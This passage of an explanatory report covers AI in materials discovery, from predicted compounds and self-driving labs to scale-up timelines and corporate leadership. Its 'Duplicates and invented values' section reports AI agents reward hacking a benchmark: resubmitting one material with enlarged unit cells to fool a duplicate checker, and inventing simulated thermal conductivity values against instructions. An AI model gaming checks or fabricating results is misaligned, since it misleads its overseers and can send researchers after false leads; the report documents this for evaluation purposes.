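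The compound is closely related to one that chemists described in 1971. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, shows that the sample has the same structure as a known oxide in which tantalum and chromium share positions in equal amounts. The known oxide was in the reference data that Zeni's team used to check for novelty, and ordered versions of it were in MatterGen's training data. The known oxide is also slightly stiffer, at 181 gigapascals.

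Juelsholt also disputes the sample's composition. Zeni's team reported one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, but they assumed when analyzing the X-ray pattern that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. Assuming realistic vibrations, Juelsholt calculates 43 percent tantalum and 57 percent chromium, which is closer to the 1971 compound than to the target. He concedes that this figure may also be inaccurate, because the original paper did not describe the X-ray instrument.

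MatterGen didn't quite copy a known compound, because nobody had previously reported the exact one-to-two mixture. But chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium form this oxide across a wide range of proportions, and picking another point in that range is an easy way to get a "new" formula. The sample therefore belongs on the "made" rung, because it has a measured property but lacks the novelty that "confirmed" requires. Juelsholt found no earlier reports of MatterGen's other published proposals, apart from some disordered iron oxides, so this one example doesn't show that most of its output is old.

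### How often do predicted compounds form?

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida ran a broader test than MatterGen's makers, who tested one compound. The Florida team tried to make 34 three-element compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable, by melting the elements together in an electric arc. The databases rely mainly on DFT, so the experiment tested the calculations that AI searches depend on rather than any one AI system.

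Eight of the 34 formed an ordered compound with the right composition. Two of the eight had a different structure from the predicted one, and a more thorough literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of them. Three compounds (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si) met the strictest standard, an ordered compound at a composition that nobody had reported. Ten other samples were disordered compounds related to the target, although the X-ray patterns of three of these fit the ordered structure equally well. Most of the remaining samples separated into several compounds, many of them known.

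The team found three features that the successes shared. The compound was below the hull in one of the databases, a neural network rated it unlikely to be disordered, and a learned model of atomic forces predicted that its structure would not distort by itself. Eight of the 11 compounds that met all three conditions formed, and none of the other 23 did. This is encouraging because the checks are easy to run and two of them use machine learning. However, the team drew the rule from these same 34 results, so it will probably do worse on the next batch. They also used only one method of synthesis, and some of the compounds that failed to form might form by another.

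Success rates also depend heavily on the kind of chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one earlier project that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a family whose rules chemists understand well, and another that made none of 15 predicted sulfides and selenides. A high success rate in one family is therefore a poor guide to a system's success across the periodic table.

### Two superconductors with a kagome lattice

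In July 2026, Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* described two compounds found with the help of machine learning, YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂. The ruthenium atoms in both form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. This arrangement can give many electrons nearly the same energy, which favours superconductivity.

*Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and software divided the work. Physicists chose the kagome family on theoretical grounds, used machine learning to speed up a screening of all its members with the same 1:3:2 formula, and ran detailed quantum calculations on promising ones. A team at Rice University made the samples and measured their magnetism, heat capacity and electrical resistance.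 YRu₃B₂ became superconducting at 0.81 kelvin and LuRu₃B₂ at 0.95 kelvin. The predicted temperatures, which vary within the paper, were two to four times the measured ones. The original screening passed over LuRu₃B₂ because its calculated vibrations suggested that the structure might be unstable.

In December 2025, the same month as the first version of the Rice and Aalto paper, two other groups independently reported that YRu₃B₂ is a superconductor. Gaggl, Misawa and colleagues (2025), in *Bulk superconductivity in the kagome metal YRu3B2*, measured a transition temperature of 0.71 kelvin in Tokyo. Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues (2025), in *YRu3B2*, measured 0.63 kelvin in Gdańsk. The superconductivity is well confirmed because three laboratories have found it.

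But it is less clear how much the discovery owed to AI. The Gdańsk group was following up a prediction from a different machine-learning study, but the Tokyo group chose the compound after analysing for itself which crystals in the family avoid a particular distortion. YRu₃B₂ was also already known. Gaggl and colleagues note that chemists had made it by 1980 and tested it for superconductivity, but only down to 1.2 kelvin, less than half a degree above the temperature at which it superconducts. The screening helped show that a known material was worth testing again, which is useful but is not the same as inventing one.

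Neither compound is close to the "better" rung. LaRu₃Si₂, a relative known since 1980, superconducts at about 7 kelvin, and the best compound from the ElementsClaw project at 6.5 kelvin. Even these temperatures require expensive cooling. Aalto's consortium hopes to find a room-temperature superconductor by 2033, but success at 1 kelvin is weak evidence that the same method can find one.

### Improving materials that already exist

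AI has a clearer record when the task is to improve a known material and a machine can measure each attempt quickly. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a robotic system that made 3,648 batches of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light. It tuned their brightness and colour purity at six target colours, then scaled up production 30-fold. Khan (2026), in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery*, reports that the Berlin company Dunia Innovations ran more than 2,500 tests of additives for supercapacitors, devices that store and release charge quickly. Its best formulation stored 45 percent more charge.

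These projects are easier to judge than a claim of a new crystal, because the result is a measured improvement and nobody needs to prove that the compound is new. They could also reach the "better" rung while skipping some lower rungs, for instance if Dunia's formulation beat the additives already on sale.

### The company study that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 working paper by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed for a few months to have measured the effect of AI on materials research across a whole company. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American firm who had received an AI tool in stages. The tool supposedly increased materials discovered by 44 percent, patent filings by 39 percent and product innovation by 17 percent.

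In May 2025, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the study, if any, describe real events. The 44 percent figure is therefore no evidence either way about whether AI speeds up discovery in industry.

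## Can a language model direct materials research by itself?

Directing research involves both large and small decisions. A battery laboratory might let an AI agent choose which of a thousand related compounds to make next and how hot to run the furnace. But somebody has already chosen which family of compounds is worth months of work, which instruments to use, and what result would count as success. If those choices are bad, the project can fail no matter how well the agent picks its samples.

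Language models now choose the next sample in real laboratories, with some success. There is much less evidence that they can make the larger decisions. When a start-up gave the models more freedom, they proposed hundreds of materials but almost no credible ways to make them.

### Five hundred candidates and one plausible recipe

Discovered Materials released Material Discovery Bench in August 2026 to test models on a real problem in chip design. AI chips use most of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Stacking the two would shorten the distance data travels and, by the company's estimate, cut the energy per bit 10- to 100-fold. But the insulating layers in a stack trap heat, so chipmakers want a material that blocks electric current and conducts heat well. This combination is unusual because the electrons that carry current through a metal also carry most of its heat.

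Each model worked as an agent for 30 to 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and used simulations to test its ideas. A candidate had to meet all of these requirements in simulation:

- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre per kelvin (silicon dioxide, the traditional chip insulator, manages about 1.4)
- a dielectric constant below 10, because a higher value slows signals and wastes energy
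- a Young's modulus, or resistance to stretching, of at least 20 gigapascals, and a shear modulus of at least 6
- dynamical stability, which means that the atoms spring back after a small push instead of settling into a different structure.

All seven models found candidates, more than 500 in total, and even the weakest, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 1.3 per run. Some of these may not be new compounds. According to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August*, the benchmark counted a material as new if there was no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions.

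The models also had to write a synthesis recipe for each candidate. Another language model graded the recipes against criteria written by thin-film specialists, who reviewed and calibrated its grading. Discovered Materials gives the verdicts for four of the models:

| Model | Critically flawed, not worth trying | Could try, but unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 (81%) | 14 (18%) | 1 (1%) |
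| Claude Fable 5 | 143 (88%) | 20 (12%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 (96%) | 10 (4%) | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The most common fault was that the recipe offered no reasonable route to the intended crystal structure. Some recipes would have been dangerous to try.

Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe. According to EconoTimes, as of 20 October 2026 it had reported no success and set no date for the next milestone. The August leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or later models, so it can't show whether the gap between finding a candidate material and knowing how to make it has narrowed since August.

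### Duplicates and invented values

Some of the agents also reward hacked, meaning they scored well on the measure of success without doing what it was meant to capture. In an early run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. The duplicate checker compared unit cells, so the agent joined several copies of the cell into a larger block, which describes the same crystal but passed the check. Claude Opus 5 submitted one material ten times in a run.

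In another run, Fable 5 made up thermal conductivity values in 15 submissions in a row, although it had been told to report only measured values (here, values from a simulation). One of its tables lists a diamond-like compound of carbon and hydrogen at 660 watts per metre per kelvin, which no simulation had produced. The number is believable because it falls between the values the agent had calculated for two similar compounds, 684 and 658. It could not have improved the final score, since the agent had also been told that the grader would recalculate every value. In a laboratory without that check, people could spend a week making a sample they chose because of a believable but invented number.

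Discovered Materials found less reward hacking in OpenAI's models, which instead tended to become confused during long runs. This difference may not hold for other work, because the testing organisation METR (2026) detected more cheating on software tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

### Lithium conductors made without air

Language models have done better in laboratories that test their proposals and return the results. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister laboratory of the A-Lab in Berkeley. The sister laboratory looks for solids that could replace the flammable liquid that carries lithium ions in today's batteries. Some lithium chlorides are promising, but traces of water can ruin them, so the robots work inside a sealed box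 filled with nitrogen.

The agents all ran on GPT-5. One looked for odd results, suggested a cause and proposed an experiment to test it. Another looked for trends across all the samples and extended them to new compositions. After the 289th sample, a Bayesian optimiser gave this agent 40 candidates at a time to choose from.

The laboratory made 352 samples in 53 days at the end of 2025. People designed the first 77 and another 12 later, and the agents proposed the remaining 263, or about three quarters. People also did some of the physical work, such as sealing each X-ray sample under a plastic film because the X-ray instrument was outside the box.

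The best sample, a chloride of lithium, manganese and scandium, had a conductivity of 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre. A very similar composition in the team's initial tests had reached only 0.046. The agent that looked for odd results found leftover ingredients in that sample's X-ray pattern and raised the furnace temperature from 450 °C to 500 °C and then 550 °C, which let the reaction go further. The troubleshooting was sensible, but the result is well short of the state of the art. Linda Nazar's group at the University of Waterloo reported about 1.5 millisiemens per centimetre for another lithium scandium chloride in 2020.

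Fei's team also reports that the agents improved with experience. A sample counted as a success if it conducted better than 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre and consisted almost entirely of spinel, the crystal structure the team wanted. One of the agents' first 75 samples succeeded, compared with four of their last 75. Even if the agents hadn't improved, five successes would split at least this unevenly between the two groups more than a third of the time. None of the 77 samples designed by people succeeded, but they aren't a fair comparison, because the team used them to test the equipment and collect starting data.

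The agents could not change the goal they were given, as the second-best family of samples shows. These samples, which combined lithium with four other metals, conducted almost as well as the best sample but always contained 15 to 30 percent of a different compound. An agent suggested that this impurity, which belongs to a known family of fast conductors, was partly responsible for the good result, and the team now thinks so too. But the agents had instructions to prefer spinels, so they ran several experiments to try to remove the impurity, and could not do so without losing the conductivity. A chemist free to change the goal might have studied the impurity instead.

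### Eighteen thin films

*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, September 2026) describes a smaller campaign at the University of Tokyo. The team's system, SynAgent, ran on GPT-5.5 and grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, the electrode material from Sony's first lithium-ion batteries. In a good film, lithium and cobalt occupy alternate layers. The team measured this order by the ratio of two X-ray peaks and asked the agent to maximize the ratio. The agent could change only the temperature of the surface the film grew on.

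SynAgent had to predict each result and alternate between temperatures it expected to work and temperatures it expected to fail. It started at 600 °C, which it thought would be close to ideal, and got a ratio of 0.001. It concluded that the best temperature was lower and predicted that 700 °C would fail, but the ratio there was 35.6. On the tenth run it predicted a ratio of 0.2 at 650 °C and measured 54.9. The next few runs showed that the best films grow between 650 and 690 °C, with a peak ratio of 61.6 at 670 °C. Between 250 and 630 °C the ratio never reached 0.1, and from 700 to 750 °C it was between 32 and 41.

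The agent's predictions were right in 15 of the 18 runs. Two of the three wrong predictions were for tests it predicted would fail, and those two tests led it to the window. If it had tested only the temperatures it predicted would work, it might have kept searching below 600 °C for much longer.

The search was easy. The team chose this material as a test because chemists already knew how strongly it depends on temperature. Eighteen films spaced evenly between 250 and 750 °C would have been about 29 degrees apart, so at least one would have fallen in the 40-degree window without any AI. SynAgent's more useful product is a written account of where growth succeeds and fails, which a scientist can trace back to the experiments. SynAgent also recorded some of its uncertainty. When electron microscope images showed bright particles on many of the failed films, it offered possible explanations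 but noted that the images could not confirm them.

### What people decided in advance

In Tokyo, people chose the material, the measure of success and the one setting the agent could adjust. In Berkeley, they chose the family of compounds, the 19 metals that could go into it and the two tests for each sample. Only the agent that investigated odd results could change the furnace temperature. For the others, software set it at three quarters of the ingredients' average melting point. The choice of tests also limited what the agents could prove. They often attributed good conductivity to the arrangement of the metal atoms, but the laboratory had no instrument to check this.

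A chemistry laboratory in Toronto has built this division of authority into its software. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent compared ways of making a known dye. Before it could start, a researcher had to approve the objective, the measure of success, the instrument settings, the number of measurements and the samples it could use. Within those limits, it worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from anyone. It spotted failed samples, and chemists later confirmed its interpretation of the results. In simulated repeats using the stored data, it reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 measurements when samples were chosen in random order.

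Material Discovery Bench gave the models more freedom. People set the problem and the thresholds, but the models could propose any compound and any way of making it. They did far worse at this than the agents in Berkeley and Tokyo at their narrower tasks. The freedom may not be the only reason, because the benchmark also gave the models no experimental results from which to improve their recipes. Discovered Materials doesn't let agents direct its own research either. Its chief executive, Advaith Sridhar, told Fernholz of TechCrunch that the agents make thousands of guesses a day while "exploring research directions" that his co-founder Akash Ramdas gives them.

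The company has since tested leading models on five harder problems, all of them unsolved. *1 Mio. Dollar für fünf ungelöste Materialprobleme der KI* (Schock, 2026) reports that the models worked alone on each problem for several days, with internet access, and made hardly any progress. The company now offers $200,000 for a solution to each, whether it comes from a professor or an AI laboratory. One problem is to explain why certain copper oxides superconduct at unusually high temperatures, and another is to improve density functional theory. People chose these problems too, but whoever solves them will have to find the method and, for the copper oxides, convince physicists that the explanation is right. Physicists have worked on the copper oxide problem since 1986, so the models' failure over a few days is weak evidence of whether they could run an ordinary research project.

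### What published papers leave out

Fedus and Cubuk's start-up, Periodic Labs, is betting that models need a laboratory's own results. In a podcast interview that 机器之心 summarised in October 2026, Fedus gave three reasons why published research is poor training data. Two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Papers often leave out details that determine whether a synthesis works. They also almost never report failures, so nearly all the experiments a model learns from are successes.

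Suppose chemists have tried one ingredient 400 times and another 50 times, and each has worked 40 times. If they publish only the successes, there will be 40 papers for each ingredient, which give a model no basis for preferring either. The laboratory notebooks would show that the first works 10 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. SynAgent's campaign is a real example, because its successful films alone could not have shown that growth stops somewhere between 630 and 650 °C.

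Fedus said that an old set of results is almost useless if nobody recorded what the experiment was for or whether it worked. Periodic Labs therefore tries to record each experiment's hypothesis, procedure and outcome together. It first asked its scientists to wear cameras, which they disliked, and now collects voice recordings and laboratory notes. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, the company's first laboratory makes materials from powders, a cheap method that suits many solids. The company plans to use this laboratory to train a model to design superconductors, then adapt the model for sale to manufacturers.

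Periodic Labs released its first model, Neon, in mid-September 2026. According to 机器之心, Neon has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the company trained it further on its own laboratory data to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. It beats GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark. The task is a sensible choice, because misread X-ray patterns were at the centre of the dispute over the A-Lab, and Fedus says that even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could interpret. Neon's result supports training on laboratory data to identify samples, but it doesn't show whether the same training would produce better recipes, because a model can be excellent at identifying a sample without being able to work out how to make it.

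### Missing data or missing skill?

The failed recipes in Material Discovery Bench could mean that the models lack data, which laboratories like Periodic's can supply. They could also mean that the models lack practical skill that chemists develop by working in the lab and that can't be learned from text or simulation.

The grader's verdicts point more to a lack of data. The grader judged only written recipes, so clumsy handling cannot explain the failures, and the most common fault was a gap in chemical knowledge. In Berkeley and Tokyo, models that started with a poor temperature corrected it once they had results. But they did so within a single family of compounds, and what they learned may not help with another. Collecting enough data could also be slow. OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction* reports that an outside laboratory ran 10,080 reactions for an organic chemistry project. The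 Berkeley laboratory, where each heating cycle takes about 21 hours, would need more than four years to process that many samples.

There is also evidence that language models lack some of the skill this work requires. *MatOS* (2026), which describes a system for running long computational studies with agents, points out that researchers learn much of what they need from experience and rarely write it down. In *Hierarchical Deep Research with Local–Web RAG* (2025), an agent proposed a material for detecting a pollutant in water. The finished sensors worked in tap water, but only after an expert replaced the chemical group that anchors the pollutant to the surface. Developers have begun to test this kind of judgment directly. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) describes a set of 100 everyday laboratory tasks that OpenAI released in November, in which models must interpret material such as microscope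 images and instrument readings from real biology experiments.

The two explanations overlap, since a voice recording of a chemist explaining why a furnace run went wrong turns some of that skill into data. A third possibility is that many of the 500 materials are impossible to make. The benchmark requires dynamical stability but sets no limit on energy above the hull, so a candidate could pass even if its atoms would have much lower energy as a different material or mix of materials. Human chemists often fail even with better-vetted targets, as the Florida team did with 26 of its 34.

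One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask a model trained on laboratory failures, a similar model without that training, and a group of experienced chemists for recipes for the same unfamiliar targets, then try all the recipes. If only the chemists succeeded, the models would be missing something that the laboratory records had not captured. If the chemists failed too, the main problem would be the choice of targets.

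## What stands between a new compound and a product?

Language models still seldom write a sound recipe for a new compound, and even with one, a laboratory usually makes only a few grams. A manufacturer may need thousands of tonnes, with every batch alike, and customers who trust the material to last for years. Meeting these needs has often taken longer than discovering the compound, and there is much less evidence that AI can speed this up.

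### Lithium iron phosphate, 1997 to 2024

In 1997, John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas at Austin reported that lithium iron phosphate could serve as a battery electrode. The material contains no cobalt, which is expensive, and it is less likely than lithium cobalt oxide to feed a fire when it overheats. But it conducts electrons so poorly that the group could extract only about 60 percent of its lithium, even at a very low current.

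Chemists largely fixed this within five years. Researchers in Montreal coated the particles with carbon in 1999. In 2001, Linda Nazar's group at Waterloo got 90 percent of the theoretical capacity from a similar mixture while discharging it in two hours. A123 Systems, a battery company founded that year, chose lithium iron phosphate for its cells, and DeWalt put them into cordless power tools in 2006.

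Cars took longer. The Chinese manufacturer BYD began selling a plug-in hybrid with a lithium iron phosphate battery in December 2008. A123 built a factory in Michigan, then announced in March 2012 that it would have to replace defective cells made there, at a cost of about $55 million. A badly calibrated welding machine, not the compound, had caused the defects. A123 filed for bankruptcy that October. In 2020 Tesla adopted the material for cars built in Shanghai, and by 2024 it accounted for nearly half of the world's electric-car battery capacity.

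The first mass-market product came nine years after the 1997 report, and widespread use in cars took more than 20 years. Lithium cobalt oxide took 11 years to reach Sony's first batteries. Perovskite solar cells took about 15 years, from the first working cell in 2009 to Oxford PV's first commercial panel shipment in 2024. Their efficiency rose quickly, but they degraded in heat, moisture and light, and buyers expect a solar panel to last 25 years.

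### Seven stages after the discovery

These stages overlap, and a failure at one can send the developers back to an earlier one.

| Stage | What the developers have to show | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable synthesis | Every batch has the same composition and performance | Trial batches |
| Durability | The material survives years of use | Ageing tests |
| Cost and supply | Ingredients are affordable and available by the tonne | Mines, refineries and contracts |
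| Pilot production | A small plant can keep quality steady | Building and adjusting equipment |
| Safety approval | Risks to workers, users and the environment are acceptable | Required tests and official reviews |
| Customer qualification | The material works inside the customer's product | The customer's tests and product schedule |
| Factory investment | A full-size plant will pay for itself | Finance and construction |

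Pilot production is needed partly because large batches heat and cool differently from small ones. A container ten times as long, wide and tall holds 1,000 times as much material but has only 100 times the surface for heat to pass through. A powder that heats evenly in a laboratory crucible may therefore react at the edge of an industrial batch long before it reacts in the middle. Chemists then have to find new settings, and sometimes a new recipe.

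### What a hundredfold speed-up saves

Suppose, for illustration, that a material takes two years to discover, three to improve in the laboratory, and seven to scale up and qualify with customers. The new total time is the sum of the three stages after each is divided by its speed-up.

| Case | Discovery | Laboratory improvement | Scale-up and qualification | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
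| Discovery 100 times faster | 0.02 | 3 | 7 | 10.02 |
| Laboratory improvement also 10 times faster | 0.02 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.32 |
| Only scale-up and qualification, twice as fast | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

Doubling the speed of the last stage would save 3.5 years, while making discovery instantaneous would save only two. This assumes that faster discovery leaves the last stage unchanged. If AI found a compound that was easier to manufacture, or predicted early that a candidate would wear out, the last stage could also take less than seven years.

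Scientists already report that work is piling up at the later stages of research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify results. The survey covered all of science and relied on the researchers' own estimates, so it is only indirect evidence about materials, and it did not cover manufacturing. But the backlog fits the calculation, because untested ideas accumulate when testing does not keep up.

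Current savings are also far from tenfold. If AI removed seven hours from every 40-hour week of laboratory improvement, the three years would become about two and a half. AI helps mostly with desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Of the scientists surveyed, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but Liao and colleagues caution that faster work on some tasks may matter little if other essential tasks remain slow.

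### Which late stages can AI shorten?

The best measured gains are in ageing tests. In 2019, Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and colleagues at MIT, Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute charged and discharged 124 lithium iron phosphate cells until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. A statistical model predicted each cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles, with an average error of about 9 percent. In 2020, the collaboration used early predictions to search through 224 ways of charging a battery in ten minutes. The search took 16 days, and the team estimated that testing every option to the end would have taken more than 500 days.

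All of those cells were the same commercial model, made by A123, so the first prediction depended on data from many nearly identical cells that had already been worn out. A new material has no such data, and it may fail in a way that none of the training examples did.

Engineers also speed up ageing by heating the sample. For a process with a single energy barrier, the usual estimate is

speed-up = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

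where E is the barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin), and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 25 °C to 60 °C makes ageing 7.7 times as fast, so a test of slightly under two years stands for 15 years of use. If the barrier is really 0.4, the same test stands for only ten years. AI could help to estimate the barrier from fewer samples. It can't guarantee that heat causes the same damage as ordinary use, and somebody still has to leave samples at normal temperature to check.

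AI can also control factory equipment. In early 2022, software from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days without human control, and the companies reported that it kept the product within specification. Similar software might help a new plant reach steady quality sooner, or notice a badly calibrated welder before it ruins many cells. But the JSR test involved an established process at an existing plant, so it did not measure how much start-up time AI saves.

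Evidence is thinnest for factory design. Software can compare layouts, simulate flows of heat and material, and draft permit applications, but builders still have to pour the foundations and suppliers have to make the furnaces. Getting approval can also cause delays. In the US, the Environmental Protection Agency has 90 days to review a chemical that is new to the market, and it often takes longer. An AI could prepare a better application, but the time saved would depend on whether the agency asked for more tests.

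### Amazon puts the customer in the loop

On 1 December 2026, Amazon announced a programme meant to deal with these late failures. According to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026), Amazon will spend up to $100 million on research using the self-driving laboratories of Lila Sciences, a start-up. The first four projects concern cooling for data centres, lower-carbon fuels for aviation and heavy transport, heat-sealable coatings for packaging, and the tiny material flaws that cause errors in quantum computers.

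Amazon says a material will count as a discovery only if it works in the real world. A coolant, for example, has to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. This is a much stricter test than predicting a crystal or getting a good laboratory measurement. Amazon is well placed to apply it because it owns the data centres and packaging lines. Its researchers can learn what the customer needs before they spend years improving the wrong property.

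The arrangement helps less with manufacturing. Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, said in The Star's *AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025) that Lila would leave it to partners and to start-ups using its platform to scale up energy breakthroughs. The company also claims that its platform has made thousands of discoveries across the life sciences, chemistry and materials, but that number means little unless we know how many became products. A new aviation fuel also has to meet an international standard before airlines can use it, even if it does well in Amazon's own tests.

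There are no results yet. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs*, notes that Amazon has not said when it expects the first ones, and cites a Reuters report that Amazon will own the discoveries through a perpetual licence. Amazon plans to open the system to drugmakers and to chemical, energy and materials companies in the second half of 2027.

### The Genesis Mission

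The US government has a much larger programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. After a year it had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Many of the projects are unrelated to new materials.

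A few projects target the slow stages. Prometheus, a group of 32 partners led by Idaho National Laboratory, plans to apply AI to the design, licensing, manufacturing and construction of nuclear plants. If it works, it could supply the missing evidence on how much time AI saves between a finished design and a working plant. SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California is connecting its instruments to computers across the national laboratories. AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that SLAC's X-ray laser will deliver up to a million pulses per second, producing data faster than people can process it. This project should speed up measurement, which matters mostly in discovery and laboratory improvement.

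Funding for the Genesis Mission is hard to total, partly because the $2.5 billion that companies have pledged is in computing, access to models and similar help. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026). Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. "We are limited by funding," said the mission's director, Darío Gil. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

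So far the programme's achievements are mainly projects started, a supercomputer called Lux, and faster computation. Gil has cited simulations of the electricity grid that run 1,000 times faster, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*. A grid operator could put that speedup to use quickly. For a new battery material, a similar speedup would help at an early stage of the process, like the hundredfold faster discovery in the calculation. The mission could also meet a target for scientific productivity without getting any new material into a factory, depending on how officials measure productivity.

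### Could new materials skip the wait?

Optimists can fairly object that the histories of batteries and solar panels are a poor guide to other products. Some products are mainly a design that software can change, such as a new mixture of ingredients already on sale, or a part that existing machines can make from a digital file. These need no new mine and perhaps no new factory. Dunia's improved supercapacitor additive is closer to these than to a new crystal. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that research fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove the bottleneck of checking results.

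A material can also start in an easier use. Lithium iron phosphate went into power tools before it went into many cars, and Sony's first lithium-ion batteries powered camcorders. A drill's battery is small, and buyers don't expect it to last 15 years. A component for a quantum computer might need only grams of material and could justify a very high price. Starting with an easier use matters for forecasts about the next few years. A compound first made in 2026 that needed seven years of scale-up and qualification would not reach customers until 2033, even if nobody had to improve it first. An easier use could get it on sale before 2030, but the sales might be tiny.

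*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can help even where physical experiments limit the speed of development, because it can compare earlier results with many hypotheses and design the next experiment to rule out more of them. Developers would then need fewer slow tests. This is plausible for finding the right furnace setting, but AI helps less when a customer requires a specific test that runs for a fixed time.

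Developers could also run more of the process in parallel. If each candidate has a one in four chance of surviving scale-up, and the failures are independent, a company that takes ten forward together has a 94 percent chance that at least one survives. It still waits seven years but is much less likely to have to start again. However, candidates from the same chemical family may all fail for the same reason, and ten pilot programmes cost far more than one.

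Overlapping the stages would save time. If three of the seven years went into building a plant and four into customer qualification, doing both at once would cut the total from 7.3 years to 4.3. In 2020, governments and drug companies paid to manufacture Covid-19 vaccines before the trials had finished. They risked wasting some of the money because each month of delay did so much harm. A battery maker has less reason to take that risk, and carmakers usually want to test cells from the production line that will supply them, so at least part of the plant has to exist first.

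## How does running a large company differ from doing its tasks?

A battery maker takes a risk if it builds a plant before its customers have finished testing the cells. An AI agent could forecast demand, compare sites and draft the permit applications. But someone still has to choose the plant over other uses of the money, persuade lenders and staff to support it, and take the blame if the customers buy elsewhere. Even if an AI became good at such decisions, it could run the company only if people gave it the necessary powers.

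### How chief executives spend their time

*How CEOs Manage Time* (Porter and Nohria, 2018), the most detailed record of the job, tracked 27 chief executives for 13 weeks each. The executives ran companies with an average revenue of $13.1 billion, and their assistants logged what they did in 15-minute blocks, day and night. They worked 62.5 hours a week and had about 37 meetings, which took up 72 percent of their working time.

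The executives spent 21 percent of their working time on strategy, 25 percent on reviews of departments and business units, another 25 percent on people and relationships, and 16 percent on the company's structure and culture. They spent 3 percent on customers, and most were dismayed to see that figure. Counted another way, they spent about 36 percent of their time reacting to events.

Porter and Nohria also found that chief executives have less freedom than their title suggests. They can't make or even approve most decisions themselves. If they overturn too many decisions others bring them, or push through a change without the support of the board and senior staff, they meet resistance later.

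All 27 executives had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives of large companies, so they may not be typical. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, studied a broader group of 1,114 heads of manufacturing firms in six countries. Half of the firms had no more than about 300 employees. Researchers phoned each executive or an assistant every day for a week. On average, the executives spent 70 percent of their time dealing with other people and the rest on supporting activities such as travel and preparation.

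An algorithm then placed each executive on a scale between two patterns of behaviour. "Managers" visited plants and met production staff or suppliers one at a time, while "leaders" brought together senior people from several departments. A score one standard deviation closer to the leader end was associated with about 7 percent higher sales from the same labour and capital. The difference did not exist before the executive arrived and took about three years to appear, which suggests that the executive helped to cause it. But Bandiera and colleagues estimate that many firms do just as well with a manager, and they warn that the leaders' results may depend on traits such as charisma. If so, an AI that copied leaders' schedules might not get the same results.

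These studies describe people, who can attend only one meeting at a time. An AI could hold hundreds of conversations at once and read every report, so it would need fewer review meetings. It would still have to get people to agree, and talking to more of them doesn't guarantee that.

### Filling the gaps in a contract

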